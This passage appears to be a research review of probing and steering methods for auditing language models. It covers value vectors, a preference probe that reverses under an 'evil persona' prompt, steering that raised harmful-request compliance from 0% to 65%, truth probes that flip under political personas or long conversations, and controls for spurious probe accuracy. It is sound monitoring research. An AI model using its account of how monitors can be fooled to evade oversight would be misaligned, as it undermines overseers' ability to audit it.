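Many of the arguments behind the data express several values at once, so vectors for neighbouring values may look similar because they come from similar texts. When the sample favoured arguments labelled with a single value, the correlation for difference in means on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. This was still well above the 0.12 for the model's raw activations, so shared labels explain only part of the correlation.

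Second, the 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors, but the tiny reported p-values assume that the pairs are independent, so they overstate the certainty. A safer test would compare the result with circles whose values are in random order. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), on detecting values in text, uses such a shuffled circle as a control.

Abootorabi and colleagues also subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one before comparing them. This removes anything common to every value, including any compliance component, and makes the circle easier to see. But an auditor who uses an uncorrected vector as a probe will also measure the common part.

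### How steering one value moves others

Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the model towards each value and measured how often it chose answers that support each of the other 19. Some vectors raise every score, and some values are easy to raise, so they first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain. With the activation-based methods, values close to the steered one tended to gain and opposing values tended to lose. With the output-optimised methods, this pattern was weak on Qwen and tended to be reversed on Llama.

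These gains and losses are relative to the averages. A vector for benevolence could raise every value's score and still appear to suppress power if power's score rose less than the others. The results show which values' scores move together, but not that steering towards one value makes a model reject the opposing value.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two conflicting values at once and often found that one dominated. For instance, conformity tended to suppress hedonism.

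A rise on a single value probe is therefore hard to interpret. If a prompt makes a model put more weight on security, a probe for conformity may rise too, even if the prompt doesn't mention obeying rules. An auditor would learn more by removing the part common to all the value readings and comparing what remains than by looking only at the reading that changed most.

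## A preference probe tested on changed personas

Unlike the value vectors in the previous section, which came from text that models wrote, the probe in Gilg and colleagues' study was trained on models' choices, with no persona prompts in the training data. The researchers then used prompts to change those choices. This tests whether a probe trained on the unprompted model can track a shift caused by a prompt.

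### From choices to a probe

The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model pick one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from ChatGPT users, competition maths problems and harmful requests, such as asking how to bribe employees for leaks. The researchers randomised the order of the two tasks in each pair so that a habit of picking the first would not favour any particular task.

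From the choices they estimated a *utility* for each task, a number μ that satisfies as well as possible

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have utilities of 1.2 and 0.2, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. An earlier forum report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction, and avoided harmful requests.

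The researchers then gave the model each task alone and recorded its activation at the end of the user's message. They fitted a ridge regression on 4,000 tasks to predict utilities from activations, used 1,000 more to set the penalty, and kept another 1,000 for testing. The regression's weights are the *preference vector*. Because each activation comes from a single task, the probe can't be detecting an ongoing choice between two tasks.

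On unseen tasks, probe scores correlated with utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. A probe could do this well by recognising a task's topic, such as maths, so Gilg and colleagues also trained probes on 13 of the 14 topics and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. Gilg and colleagues calculated these after pooling the predictions from all the topics, so they partly reflect ranking whole topics correctly, such as harmful requests below maths. The probe may rank tasks within an unseen topic less well.

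### The text-encoder baseline

As a text-only baseline, Gilg and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, using the same utilities as labels. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat it, by a larger margin on unseen topics.

How much Gemma's probe outperforms a text encoder depends on the encoder. The forum report first used one with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's probe. A commenter objected that this was not a fair baseline. A rerun with Qwen3 embeddings did almost as well as a probe on Gemma before its instruction training, which had reached 0.63. A stronger encoder might close more of the gap.

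### Prompts that state a liking

The simplest tests of preference shifts used prompts that state a liking or dislike for one of eight subjects, such as "you adore cheese". For each task, the researchers compared the change in how often the model chose it with the change in the task's probe score. The correlation was about 0.95 on tasks about the subject in the prompt and 0.65 over all tasks, with the latter figure coming from the forum report.

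The correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it sounds, because half of the prompts express a liking and half a dislike. A probe that detected only this difference would probably get a high correlation too.

Gilg and colleagues made the test harder by placing the subject in a different type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. The correlation on targeted tasks was 0.86 with prompts about the subject alone. They also wrote opposing prompts, one for a model that loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and one for a model that loves maths and finds cheese boring. The correlation was 0.88 over 48 such conditions. Both prompts mention cheese and maths, so a probe that detected only whether a topic was mentioned would score the problem about the same under each.

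The subtlest prompts were ten-sentence biographies in two versions that differed by one sentence, which gave the character either an interest in something or an aversion to it. In 40 comparisons of the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 and second in the other four. The biographies contained no instruction about which task to choose, although they did assign the model a persona.

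### The evil persona

The hardest test used a persona whose preferences oppose the default assistant's. Its prompt begins "You are Damien Kross" and describes a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and is disgusted by constructive tasks. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics. After each request, they inserted a full answer that complied with the request, as if Gemma had written it, and recorded the probe's score at the end of that answer. The table shows the average score for harmful conversations minus the average for benign ones.

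| Persona prompt | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |
| Shift | +5.67 | +2.22 |

With the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful conversations higher, but the encoder, given the same conversations, still scored the benign ones higher. Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector represents something that depends on the persona, rather than a descriptive feature of the task.

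But the encoder probe's predictions also moved, by about two fifths of the full shift if the two probes' scales are comparable, as they roughly should be when both predict the same utilities. The text also contains the information needed to predict a full reversal, since anyone who reads the Damien Kross prompt can guess which request he would prefer. A linear probe on one encoder did not extract this information, but a capable language model reading the prompt still might.

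As a control, the researchers used a persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap between the probe's readings on harmful and benign conversations but did not reverse it. So not every elaborate persona causes a reversal, but even a persona with no interest in harm can narrow the gap.

### Parallel results on truth and politics

The reversal on harm appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the inserted answer. An appendix to the paper reports the same kind of test for other contrasts:

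| Contrast | Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful vs benign, read after the request | Evil persona | Gap narrows | Gap narrows |
| Harmful vs benign, read after the answer | Evil persona | Gap reverses | Gap narrows |
| True vs false statements | Compulsive liar | Gap reverses | Smaller effect |
| Left-wing vs right-wing claims, read after the answer | Democrat or Republican | Gap weakens unevenly | Gap reverses between parties |

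Before the model answered, the encoder distinguished harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did (first row). This matters for anyone who hopes to catch a shift that early.

For the political test, Gilg and colleagues rewrote opinion-survey items as first-person claims and inserted them as the model's answers. One prompt made the model a progressive Democrat and the other a conservative Republican. In Qwen, the party in the prompt determined which side's claims the probe scored higher. The probe was trained on task choices rather than political labels, so partisan vocabulary is a less likely explanation for this result than it would be for a probe trained on lawmakers.

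However, a conservative claim also resembles a conservative prompt in content, and a method that reads only the text could detect the similarity. Without a persona prompt, the encoder separated the two sides' claims about as well as the preference vector did. Gilg and colleagues name the reversal on harm in Gemma, not the political one in Qwen, as the clearest case that the encoder fails to reproduce. The evidence that activations provide information beyond the text is therefore weaker for politics than for harm.

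In Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on the preference vector. Under the compulsive liar prompt, they scored 1.84 standard deviations lower. An instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's reading, so this result, too, does not show an advantage over text.

The reversal is compatible with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which found that truth probes' readings change little when a prompt makes a model play a historical figure. Even fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers moved the readings for the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Those probes were trained on statements labelled true or false, while the preference vector was trained on the model's choices. A character who loves lying would favour false statements while still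 knowing which ones are false, so a prompt could reverse the preference vector's reading and leave a truth probe's almost unchanged.

### Transfer to other personas

Average scores can reverse even when a probe predicts individual tasks poorly. Gilg and colleagues therefore measured Gemma's utilities again under six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. They then tested how well the original probe predicted each persona's utilities from activations recorded under that persona. Their baseline was the correlation between the persona's utilities and the default assistant's. A probe that always predicted the assistant's preferences would score no higher than this baseline.

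The probe beat this baseline for every persona, but its correlation for Damien Kross was low. His utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's and at 0.243 with the probe's predictions. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the probe would put two random tasks in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 45% for the assistant's own preferences and 50% for guessing. The low correlation fits the finding that when the researchers read the probe after the request, as they did here, the gap between harmful and benign tasks only narrowed.

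The researchers then trained a probe on each persona and applied it to all the others. All 42 combinations beat the baseline, with an average correlation of about 0.44. However, the predictions were strongly biased towards the training persona. Among the six prompted personas, a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the active persona. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore understate how far a prompt has shifted the model's preferences. Training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71, with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000.

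The forum report had found no transfer to a persona it called the sadist, which appears to use the same prompt as Damien Kross. The correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.38 for a milder villain. It is unclear why the result improved to 0.243 in the later paper. The forum report used a slightly different layer, token and set of tasks, but the later paper found that nearby layers and tokens give similar probes. The improvement may depend on details that an auditor would have no way to choose in advance.

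Transfer was weaker still when training, rather than a prompt, had changed the preferences. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist that picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The default assistant's probe predicted its own model's utilities at 0.94 but the sadist's at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted its own model's at 0.71 but the assistant's at 0.05. This failure matters less for an audit of prompts, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the assistant's probe beat the baseline on all 11 versions that other researchers had trained to have a particular character, and reached 0.25 on a misaligned one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress different personas' preferences into shared directions, while a larger one keeps them more separate. If so, results from Gemma may not carry over to the much larger models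 that companies deploy.

### Steering, and other directions that work

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. At layer 23, with a vector 6% as long as a typical activation, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when the signs were swapped. A random direction of the same length had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one of the two tasks was harmful. It also worked under all six personas, moving the rate at which the model chose a task between 5% and 95% on average.

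In the forum report, steering had moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, and only on pairs where the model was already undecided. The layer probably explains much of the difference. The report's direction came from layer 31, close to where the probe predicts best, but in the later paper steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26.

Steering barely worked in Qwen. Across six layers, the largest change in choices was six percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities better. Vectors up to 40 times as strong never moved choices by more than 17 points. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only a few of its components, which may make a single vector less effective. The clean political reversal occurred in Qwen, where the vector has not been shown to influence choices.

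Gemma doesn't depend on the vector either. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same. When they removed a random direction instead, only 75% to 96% did. That is odd for a control, because one random direction among 5,376 should contain very little of the relevant information. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions and that removing a random one disturbs some of them.

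Some of those other directions also predict preferences. The researchers removed the preference vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The new probes predicted preferences for tasks like those in the training set almost as well as the original probe did. They did much worse on unseen topics, which suggests that they rely on topic. Yet the first new probe predicted preferences under other personas about as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with the original's 0.58. Two auditors could therefore monitor perpendicular directions, both with good validation scores, and reach different conclusions about the same prompt.

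### Preference or compliance?

A persona prompt specifies preferences for the model to adopt, so the preference vector might measure how well a task fits the prompt. That would make it similar to the compliance component that Han and colleagues found in their value vectors. All the shift tests are compatible with this explanation. For example, a threatening letter fits a prompt that describes Damien Kross.

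Some of the steering results look like compliance too. Under the Kross prompt, Gemma refused to play the character when asked what makes a meaningful life. With the preference vector added, it answered as Kross and relished other people's misfortune. With no persona prompt, Gemma fulfilled 65% of harmful requests when the vector was added, up from 0%, and refused some harmless ones when it was subtracted.

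Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the model choose a task that its persona prompt tells it to dislike. If the vector simply made the model follow its prompt more closely, such choices should become rarer. This answers the simple version of the objection, but not the subtler possibility that the vector represents "this is the task the prompt asks for". Adding it to the words of any task could then make the model treat that task as the requested one, and the model would choose it by following its prompt.

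The open-ended steering results better answer the subtler objection, that the vector represents compliance. With no persona prompt, steering the model far in either direction could end in a refusal. Subtracting the vector made the model treat ordinary requests as dangerous, while adding it made the model assertive and disdainful, and at least once it refused a task as beneath it. Strengthening a direction for compliance should not produce a refusal. These are individual examples, though, and the 65% figure shows that adding the vector more often makes the model comply.

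The Llama characters are further evidence against the objection, since their preferences came from training and there was no persona prompt to obey. The biographies are weaker evidence against it. The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that the vector measures only obedience to a persona prompt, but it doesn't show how much of a given rise comes from obedience, which an auditor would need to know.

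Three small models moved right on economics when Bernardelle and colleagues gave them a left-libertarian label. Testing the preference vector on these models could help to show whether it tracks a model's answers or its label. If the vector scored right-wing economic claims higher, it would be tracking the answers, and if it scored them lower, it would be tracking the label. La Cava and Tagarelli's records of good deeds would also be useful, because they shift choices without any instruction about what to prefer.

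Even then, the shift would already be visible in the model's behaviour. The same is true of every shift that Gilg and colleagues used to validate the probe, because they measured preferences through the model's choices. Anyone who suspected the cheese prompt could have asked the model to choose between tasks. The probe needs only one reading per task instead of about 15 comparisons, but the study contains no case in which the probe revealed a shift while the model's choices looked normal.

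## Truth and morality probes under liberal and conservative personas

In Gemma, an evil persona reversed the preference vector's reading of harmful tasks without changing the vector itself. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked for a similar effect using political personas and probes for truth and morality. Their persona prompts were "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with replications on seven other models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

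### How a persona rearranges concepts

Before testing any probe, Kozlowski and colleagues measured how the model relates concepts. They put each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as "What does '[word]' mean to you?", and averaged the activations at the last token. They also built 33 semantic axes, including good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis is the difference in activations between two opposed words, averaged over ten such pairs. They recomputed the word activations and the axes under every system prompt, at layer 24 of 32.

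A word's position on an axis is the cosine between its activation and the axis. With no system prompt, words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were unrelated (r = 0.02), and with the helpful-assistant prompt they were weakly correlated (0.21). Words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79).

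The angles between the axes also changed. The table shows some of their cosines, where a positive value means that the two axes point in broadly the same direction.

| Pair of concepts | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and "us" (versus "them") | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Collective and successful | 0.38 | close to 0 |
| Hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
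| Hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |

To produce these changes, the persona prompt must affect the activations of different words differently. Adding one fixed vector to every activation would not change the axes, because each axis is a difference between word activations and the subtraction would cancel the vector.

To see whether models rearrange concepts in the same way, the researchers subtracted the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's for all 528 pairs of axes. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The researchers also trained separate word embeddings, which place words according to the words around them, on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. The shifts that a one-sentence prompt causes in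 a model's concepts therefore roughly match the differences between liberal and conservative writing.

Much of both correlations may come from the liberal–conservative axis alone. It appears in only 32 of the 528 pairs, but in Llama its cosine with the us–them axis changes by 1.00, about ten times the average change over all pairs. Partisans can be expected to speak well of their own side, so recomputing the correlations without this axis would better show whether the personas reproduce the rest of each ideology.

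The rearrangement also predicts some of the model's judgements. Kozlowski and colleagues asked the model whether it associated a word more with, say, "good" or "bad" while steering it along a different axis, such as soft–hard, and measured how far the steering spilled over into the answer. Under the conservative persona, the spillovers had a correlation of 0.74 with that persona's own cosines, 0.64 with the helpful assistant's and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Under the liberal persona, the correlations were 0.59 with its own cosines, 0.54 with the assistant's and 0.44 with the conservative persona's. Where the two personas' cosines differed more, their spillovers did too (r = 0.69).

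Some of this result may be a direct effect of adding the steering vector to the activation. The researchers added it at the token that produces the answer, where a vector that overlaps with the direction for "good" will tend to make the word "good" more likely, whether or not the model relies on that overlap in its normal processing. The vector was also a third as long as the activation, compared with 6% in Gilg and colleagues' experiment.

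### Fixed probes with changing verdicts

For the monitoring test, the researchers trained probes on material without political content. The truth data were 4,596 pairs of true and false statements based on Wikipedia articles. One pair consists of a true statement that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film and a false statement that it is a romantic comedy. The morality data were 4,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick.

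They built three kinds of probe for each concept. Two were logistic regressions, one on the whole activation and one on eight sparse-autoencoder features. The third combined hand-picked word vectors, such as those for "accurate" and "erroneous", which makes it less able to learn accidental features of the training sentences. They trained all three on activations recorded with an empty system prompt, at the last token before the model replies.

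On new uncontroversial statements, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate without a persona, and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-feature truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one.

The controversial material consisted of 360 factual claims on 12 topics, such as climate change and election integrity, and 300 actions on 30 topics, such as abortion and gun ownership. Half of each set was meant to appeal to liberals and half to conservatives. The probes' outputs on both sets shifted with the persona. The median probability that a conservative moral stance was "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. For liberal factual claims, the ordinary linear probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86% without a persona and 98% under the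 liberal one. The median for these claims was well below 50% for all three probes under the conservative persona.

Each probe uses the same direction throughout, so the change must come from the activations for the statements. This makes the result easier to interpret than the word correlations, where the axes and the words both moved.

Conservative factual claims were partly an exception. They scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but many stayed on the "untrue" side under both. Similarly, the model rarely denied climate change in its own answers, even when told to respond as a conservative Republican. A probe that detected only the party named in the prompt should treat climate denial like any other conservative claim. Cases where the model doesn't follow the persona can therefore show whether a probe detects the instruction or the stance the model takes.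 Here the probe's scores seem to agree with the model's answers, but the study compares groups of claims and doesn't show whether the two agree on individual claims.

The replications tested only two of the three probes, because the third used a sparse autoencoder specific to Llama 3.1 8B. In most models, the gap between the personas appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. Only one statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected, for the linear truth probe on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B.

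### A failed monitor or a working detector

Kozlowski and colleagues present the changing verdicts as a problem for monitoring, and they are a problem for a truth monitor. One of their examples is the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 US election, which is false whichever persona the model adopts. If a persona makes the model more likely to assert this claim and also makes the probe score it as true, the monitor fails when it is most needed. Testing the probe on ordinary facts would not reveal this failure, because its accuracy on them hardly changes.

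An auditor looking for a stance shift wants a probe score that depends on the prompt. If the statement is word-for-word the same under each prompt, neither its topic nor any viewpoint it describes can explain a change in its score. The main doubts about the probes trained on US lawmakers therefore do not apply here. Like the preference vector, the truth and morality probes were trained without political labels.

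Using the probes this way is best justified for moral stances. There is no agreed answer on gun ownership or abortion, so a morality monitor's verdict that changes with the prompt isn't simply an error and may measure the model's position in that context.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A shift can also build up over a conversation, without a persona in the system prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They attached both possible answers to yes/no questions, recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No", and trained a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Their measure is a margin:

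margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the other answer]

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers higher.

In a three-turn exchange about "opposite day", the user asked for reversed answers and the model gave two. This was enough to make the margin negative on science questions that the probe had not seen. The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the direction had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

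Even this more robust direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general ones. The chakra result is easier to interpret because in the consciousness questions, a denial of experience is labeled as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute.

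Several comparisons suggest that the direction follows the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the reading alternated with the speaker. Scripts written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma. Science fiction stories on similar themes moved the reading much less, so unusual content alone isn't enough to produce the larger shifts. However, the set of conversations was small, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change.

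The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that made the model more likely to say "yes" in an empty context. Steering along it made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but had its usual effect in the consciousness conversation. A steering test on short prompts is therefore weak evidence about what a direction will do fifty messages into a conversation.

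### Why historical personas moved truth probes so little

These results seem to conflict with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where truth probes' readings changed little under historical personas. That study compared falsehoods a character would have believed, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, with falsehoods the character would have rejected. A system prompt opened a gap of 0.86 between the two groups on the probe's log-odds scale, but it did not move the believed falsehoods into the range of true statements. It also did not lower the scores of truths the character's era rejected any more than those of truths the era accepted. By contrast, Kozlowski and colleagues' conservative persona pushed typical liberal claims from "true" to "untrue".

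The type of claim may explain the difference. Almost nobody today argues for the aether, and models are trained on many texts by people who reject it. Claims about elections and gun laws have committed defenders on both sides, so a model has two well-developed views to draw on. The uncontroversial statements in Kozlowski and colleagues' own experiment also did not shift.

The choice of token at which activations are read may also matter. The historical study used the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, where the activations may already reflect the model's upcoming verdict. For words, averaging over all the tokens after the system prompt roughly halved the differences between the two personas' cosines, although the pattern of differences stayed almost the same (r = 0.95). Scoring the same political claims at both positions would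 show how much of the effect depends on the upcoming reply.

### A test with a fixed set of statements

The changing verdicts suggest a way to test an unknown prompt, although Kozlowski and colleagues did not try it. An auditor would take a fixed set of statements in opposed pairs, with a liberal statement L and a conservative statement C on the same subject. The auditor would then record the probe's score s for every statement, once with the suspect prompt and once without it. The shift towards conservative is the average over all pairs of

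[s_with(C) − s_without(C)] − [s_with(L) − s_without(L)]

Suppose the prompt changes the score of a conservative statement from −0.5 to −0.9 and that of its liberal counterpart from 1.2 to −0.6. Both scores fall, but the liberal one falls more, so the shift is −0.4 − (−1.8) = 1.4 towards conservative.

Scores should be subtracted within pairs because a prompt can shift all of them at once. In the historical study, persona prompts lowered truth scores for every kind of statement in one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, by 2.38 for plain truths, 1.88 for falsehoods the character would reject and 0.91 for falsehoods the character would believe. An auditor who looked only at the last figure would conclude that playing Darwin made the model doubt Darwin's beliefs. However, scores fell by 0.97 less for falsehoods the character would believe than for those the character would reject. These figures illustrate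 the danger of unpaired scores, but they are weaker evidence of belief, because in that layer the probe could not tell true statements from false ones in chat format.

The auditor should use raw scores rather than probabilities. Llama already leans liberal without a system prompt, so a liberal prompt has little room to raise the probability. A rise from 86% to 98% is only 12 percentage points, but it increases the log-odds from 1.8 to 3.9.

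The set should also include uncontroversial statements. If the probe stops separating true from false among these, the prompt has made the probe unreliable, including on political statements. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, since Lampinen and colleagues' probe still worked on general science while it gave reversed readings on chakras.

To test a long conversation, the auditor can add each statement to a separate copy of the conversation, so that one statement doesn't influence the next. The test question should not reveal its purpose, because a question that sounds like an audit might undo the shift it is meant to detect. Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakra conversation with the user saying the model had been "undergoing evaluation" and the model criticising its own answers, and the reading moved much of the way back towards the factual side.

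### What could confound the test

Added text can change a truth score without changing any stance. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each statement and measured the effect on truth probes. For probes trained without premises in Llama 2 7B, an unrelated or scrambled premise typically moved the score about as far as a relevant one. This comparison ignores the direction of each change, so some of the changes may cancel out over many statements. For probes trained on examples with premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise had roughly 0.4 to 0.8 times the effect of a relevant one. An auditor should therefore train the probe under a variety of harmless prompts, not only with an empty one.

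Cancelling may not be enough, because harmless text can also favour one side. In the historical study, giving Llama 3.3 70B a list of facts from a character's life instead of a system prompt produced a gap of 0.88 in favour of the character's beliefs. Facts from other characters' lives still produced a gap of 0.67, about three quarters as large, and encyclopedia-style facts produced one of 0.33. Neither of these controls produced a positive gap in Qwen 3 8B, so the problem depends on the model. Useful controls for a political test would be prompts that discuss politics at length without asking the model to take a side, and biographies of people with no known politics.

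The wording of the question also affects which direction a truth probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two kinds of probe had almost perpendicular directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained with differently worded questions were much more alike. The auditor should train the probe with the question used in the test.

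A suspect prompt that tells the model to judge correctness could rotate the truth direction, and a fixed probe would then misclassify statements on which the model's position had not changed. The political personas probably did not cause a large rotation, because the same probes still classified ordinary statements well.

A prompt may also be easier to detect when it opposes the model's default. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a model's truth vectors with and without added context. The vectors turned further when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. If a model leans liberal, a conservative prompt might therefore give a larger reading than an equally forceful liberal one. Calibrating the test with prompts of known strength in both directions would reveal any such imbalance.

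The hardest confound to remove is that a probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. Under all three instructions, linear probes could predict the model's answer from the activation just before it. Kozlowski and colleagues applied their probes at a similar point, so the changes in their probes' verdicts may show only that a model told to respond as a conservative is about to do so, which its reply would reveal anyway.

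The historical study offers some evidence that a truth probe detects more than what a character would say. A probe trained to separate falsehoods the character would believe from falsehoods the character would reject was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). In models fine-tuned on in-character answers, a statement's truth score was also weakly correlated (0.21) with whether the model would defend the statement when challenged. But this evidence comes from readings at the end of the statement rather than immediately before an answer.

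Three prompts could separate the coming answer from the stance that shapes later advice:

| Prompt | Direct answers | Later advice |
|---|---|---|
| Respond as a conservative throughout | Conservative | Conservative |
| Answer direct questions neutrally, but slant advice to the right | Neutral | Conservative |
| Predict a conservative's answers to direct questions, but give advice as usual | Conservative | Usual |

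The auditor would first check that the model's behaviour matches the table. A probe that detects only the answer the model is about to give should shift for the top and bottom prompts, while a probe that detects the stance behind the advice should shift for the top and middle prompts. The middle prompt resembles the secret-activist prompts from Phan and colleagues, which produced slanted answers that looked neutral. Under that prompt, the auditor would learn nothing from direct questions, so a shift in the probe's reading would provide information that the model's answers do not.

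## Control tests for spurious directions, from a study of political censorship

A probe's reading can change with a prompt for reasons unrelated to stance, and high accuracy does little to rule these out. Frank (2026) showed this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a study of political censorship in language models, most of them from Chinese companies.

Frank used 24 questions on six topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, Tibet and Xinjiang. Each question had a matching control on a subject unrelated to the party. For nine models with downloadable weights, Frank recorded the activation at the last token of each question and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. The probes were 100% accurate in every model, at every layer tested.

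That is weak evidence that the models represent political sensitivity. Frank trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate questions about food from questions about technology, and it also reached 100% at all 12 layers tested. So did probes for science versus history and geography versus music. Frank then randomly shuffled the labels of the 48 political and control questions 200 times, and probes trained on the shuffled labels still scored 100% from layer 3 onwards.

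### Why 48 questions are too few

Frank computed these scores on the questions used to train the probes. An activation h in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights to adjust. The probe classifies every question correctly if its weights w make w·h equal 1 for each question with one label and −1 for each question with the other. This gives 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels as long as no question's activation is a weighted sum of the others.

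Take just two activations with two entries each, (2, 1) and (1, 1). To score the first as 1 and the second as −1, a probe can use the weights (2, −3):

2×2 − 3×1 = 1 and 2×1 − 3×1 = −1

The weights (−2, 3) give the opposite labels, and (0, 1) scores both activations as 1. The probe can produce all four possible labellings of these two activations, but adding a third makes some labellings impossible. If the third is (3, 2), the sum of the other two, its score is the sum of their scores, so the probe can't label it negative while labelling both others positive.

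With 48 questions and 4,096 dimensions, a probe is far from that limit. There are about 280 trillion ways to divide 48 questions into two groups, and a linear probe can fit practically any of them. The penalty on large weights keeps the probe's outputs from reaching exactly 1 and −1, but it classifies a question correctly as long as the output has the right sign.

The two controls reveal different problems. Shuffled labels show that the probe has enough capacity to fit any labels, even random ones. The food and technology questions show that two groups of texts are easy to separate when their subjects differ, even if the difference has nothing to do with politics. More data could fix the first problem but not the second. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, therefore uses both a random-label task, based on work by Hewitt and Liang in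 2019, and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

### Holding out a whole topic

A more informative test is to train the probe on five of the six topics and apply it to the sixth, then repeat this for each topic. Frank did this in eight models, and the average accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen questions fell to about 50%, because random labels contain no pattern that could generalize.

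The shuffled-label comparison used splits balanced by label instead of held-out topics. On those splits, probes trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100%, but in two models they beat probes trained on shuffled labels by only about 20 points. Frank's follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), reports the same comparison with whole topics held out. The political probes scored 91% to 100%, and the shuffled-label probes scored at chance.

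The accuracies for held-out topics are less precise than they look because they rest on few questions. The paper lists topic sizes that add up to 24 questions, but its accuracies fit topics twice as large. Counting controls, that would be 16 questions for Tiananmen and only four each for Hong Kong and Covid. If so, Qwen3-8B's 97.9% is one Xinjiang question short of a perfect score.

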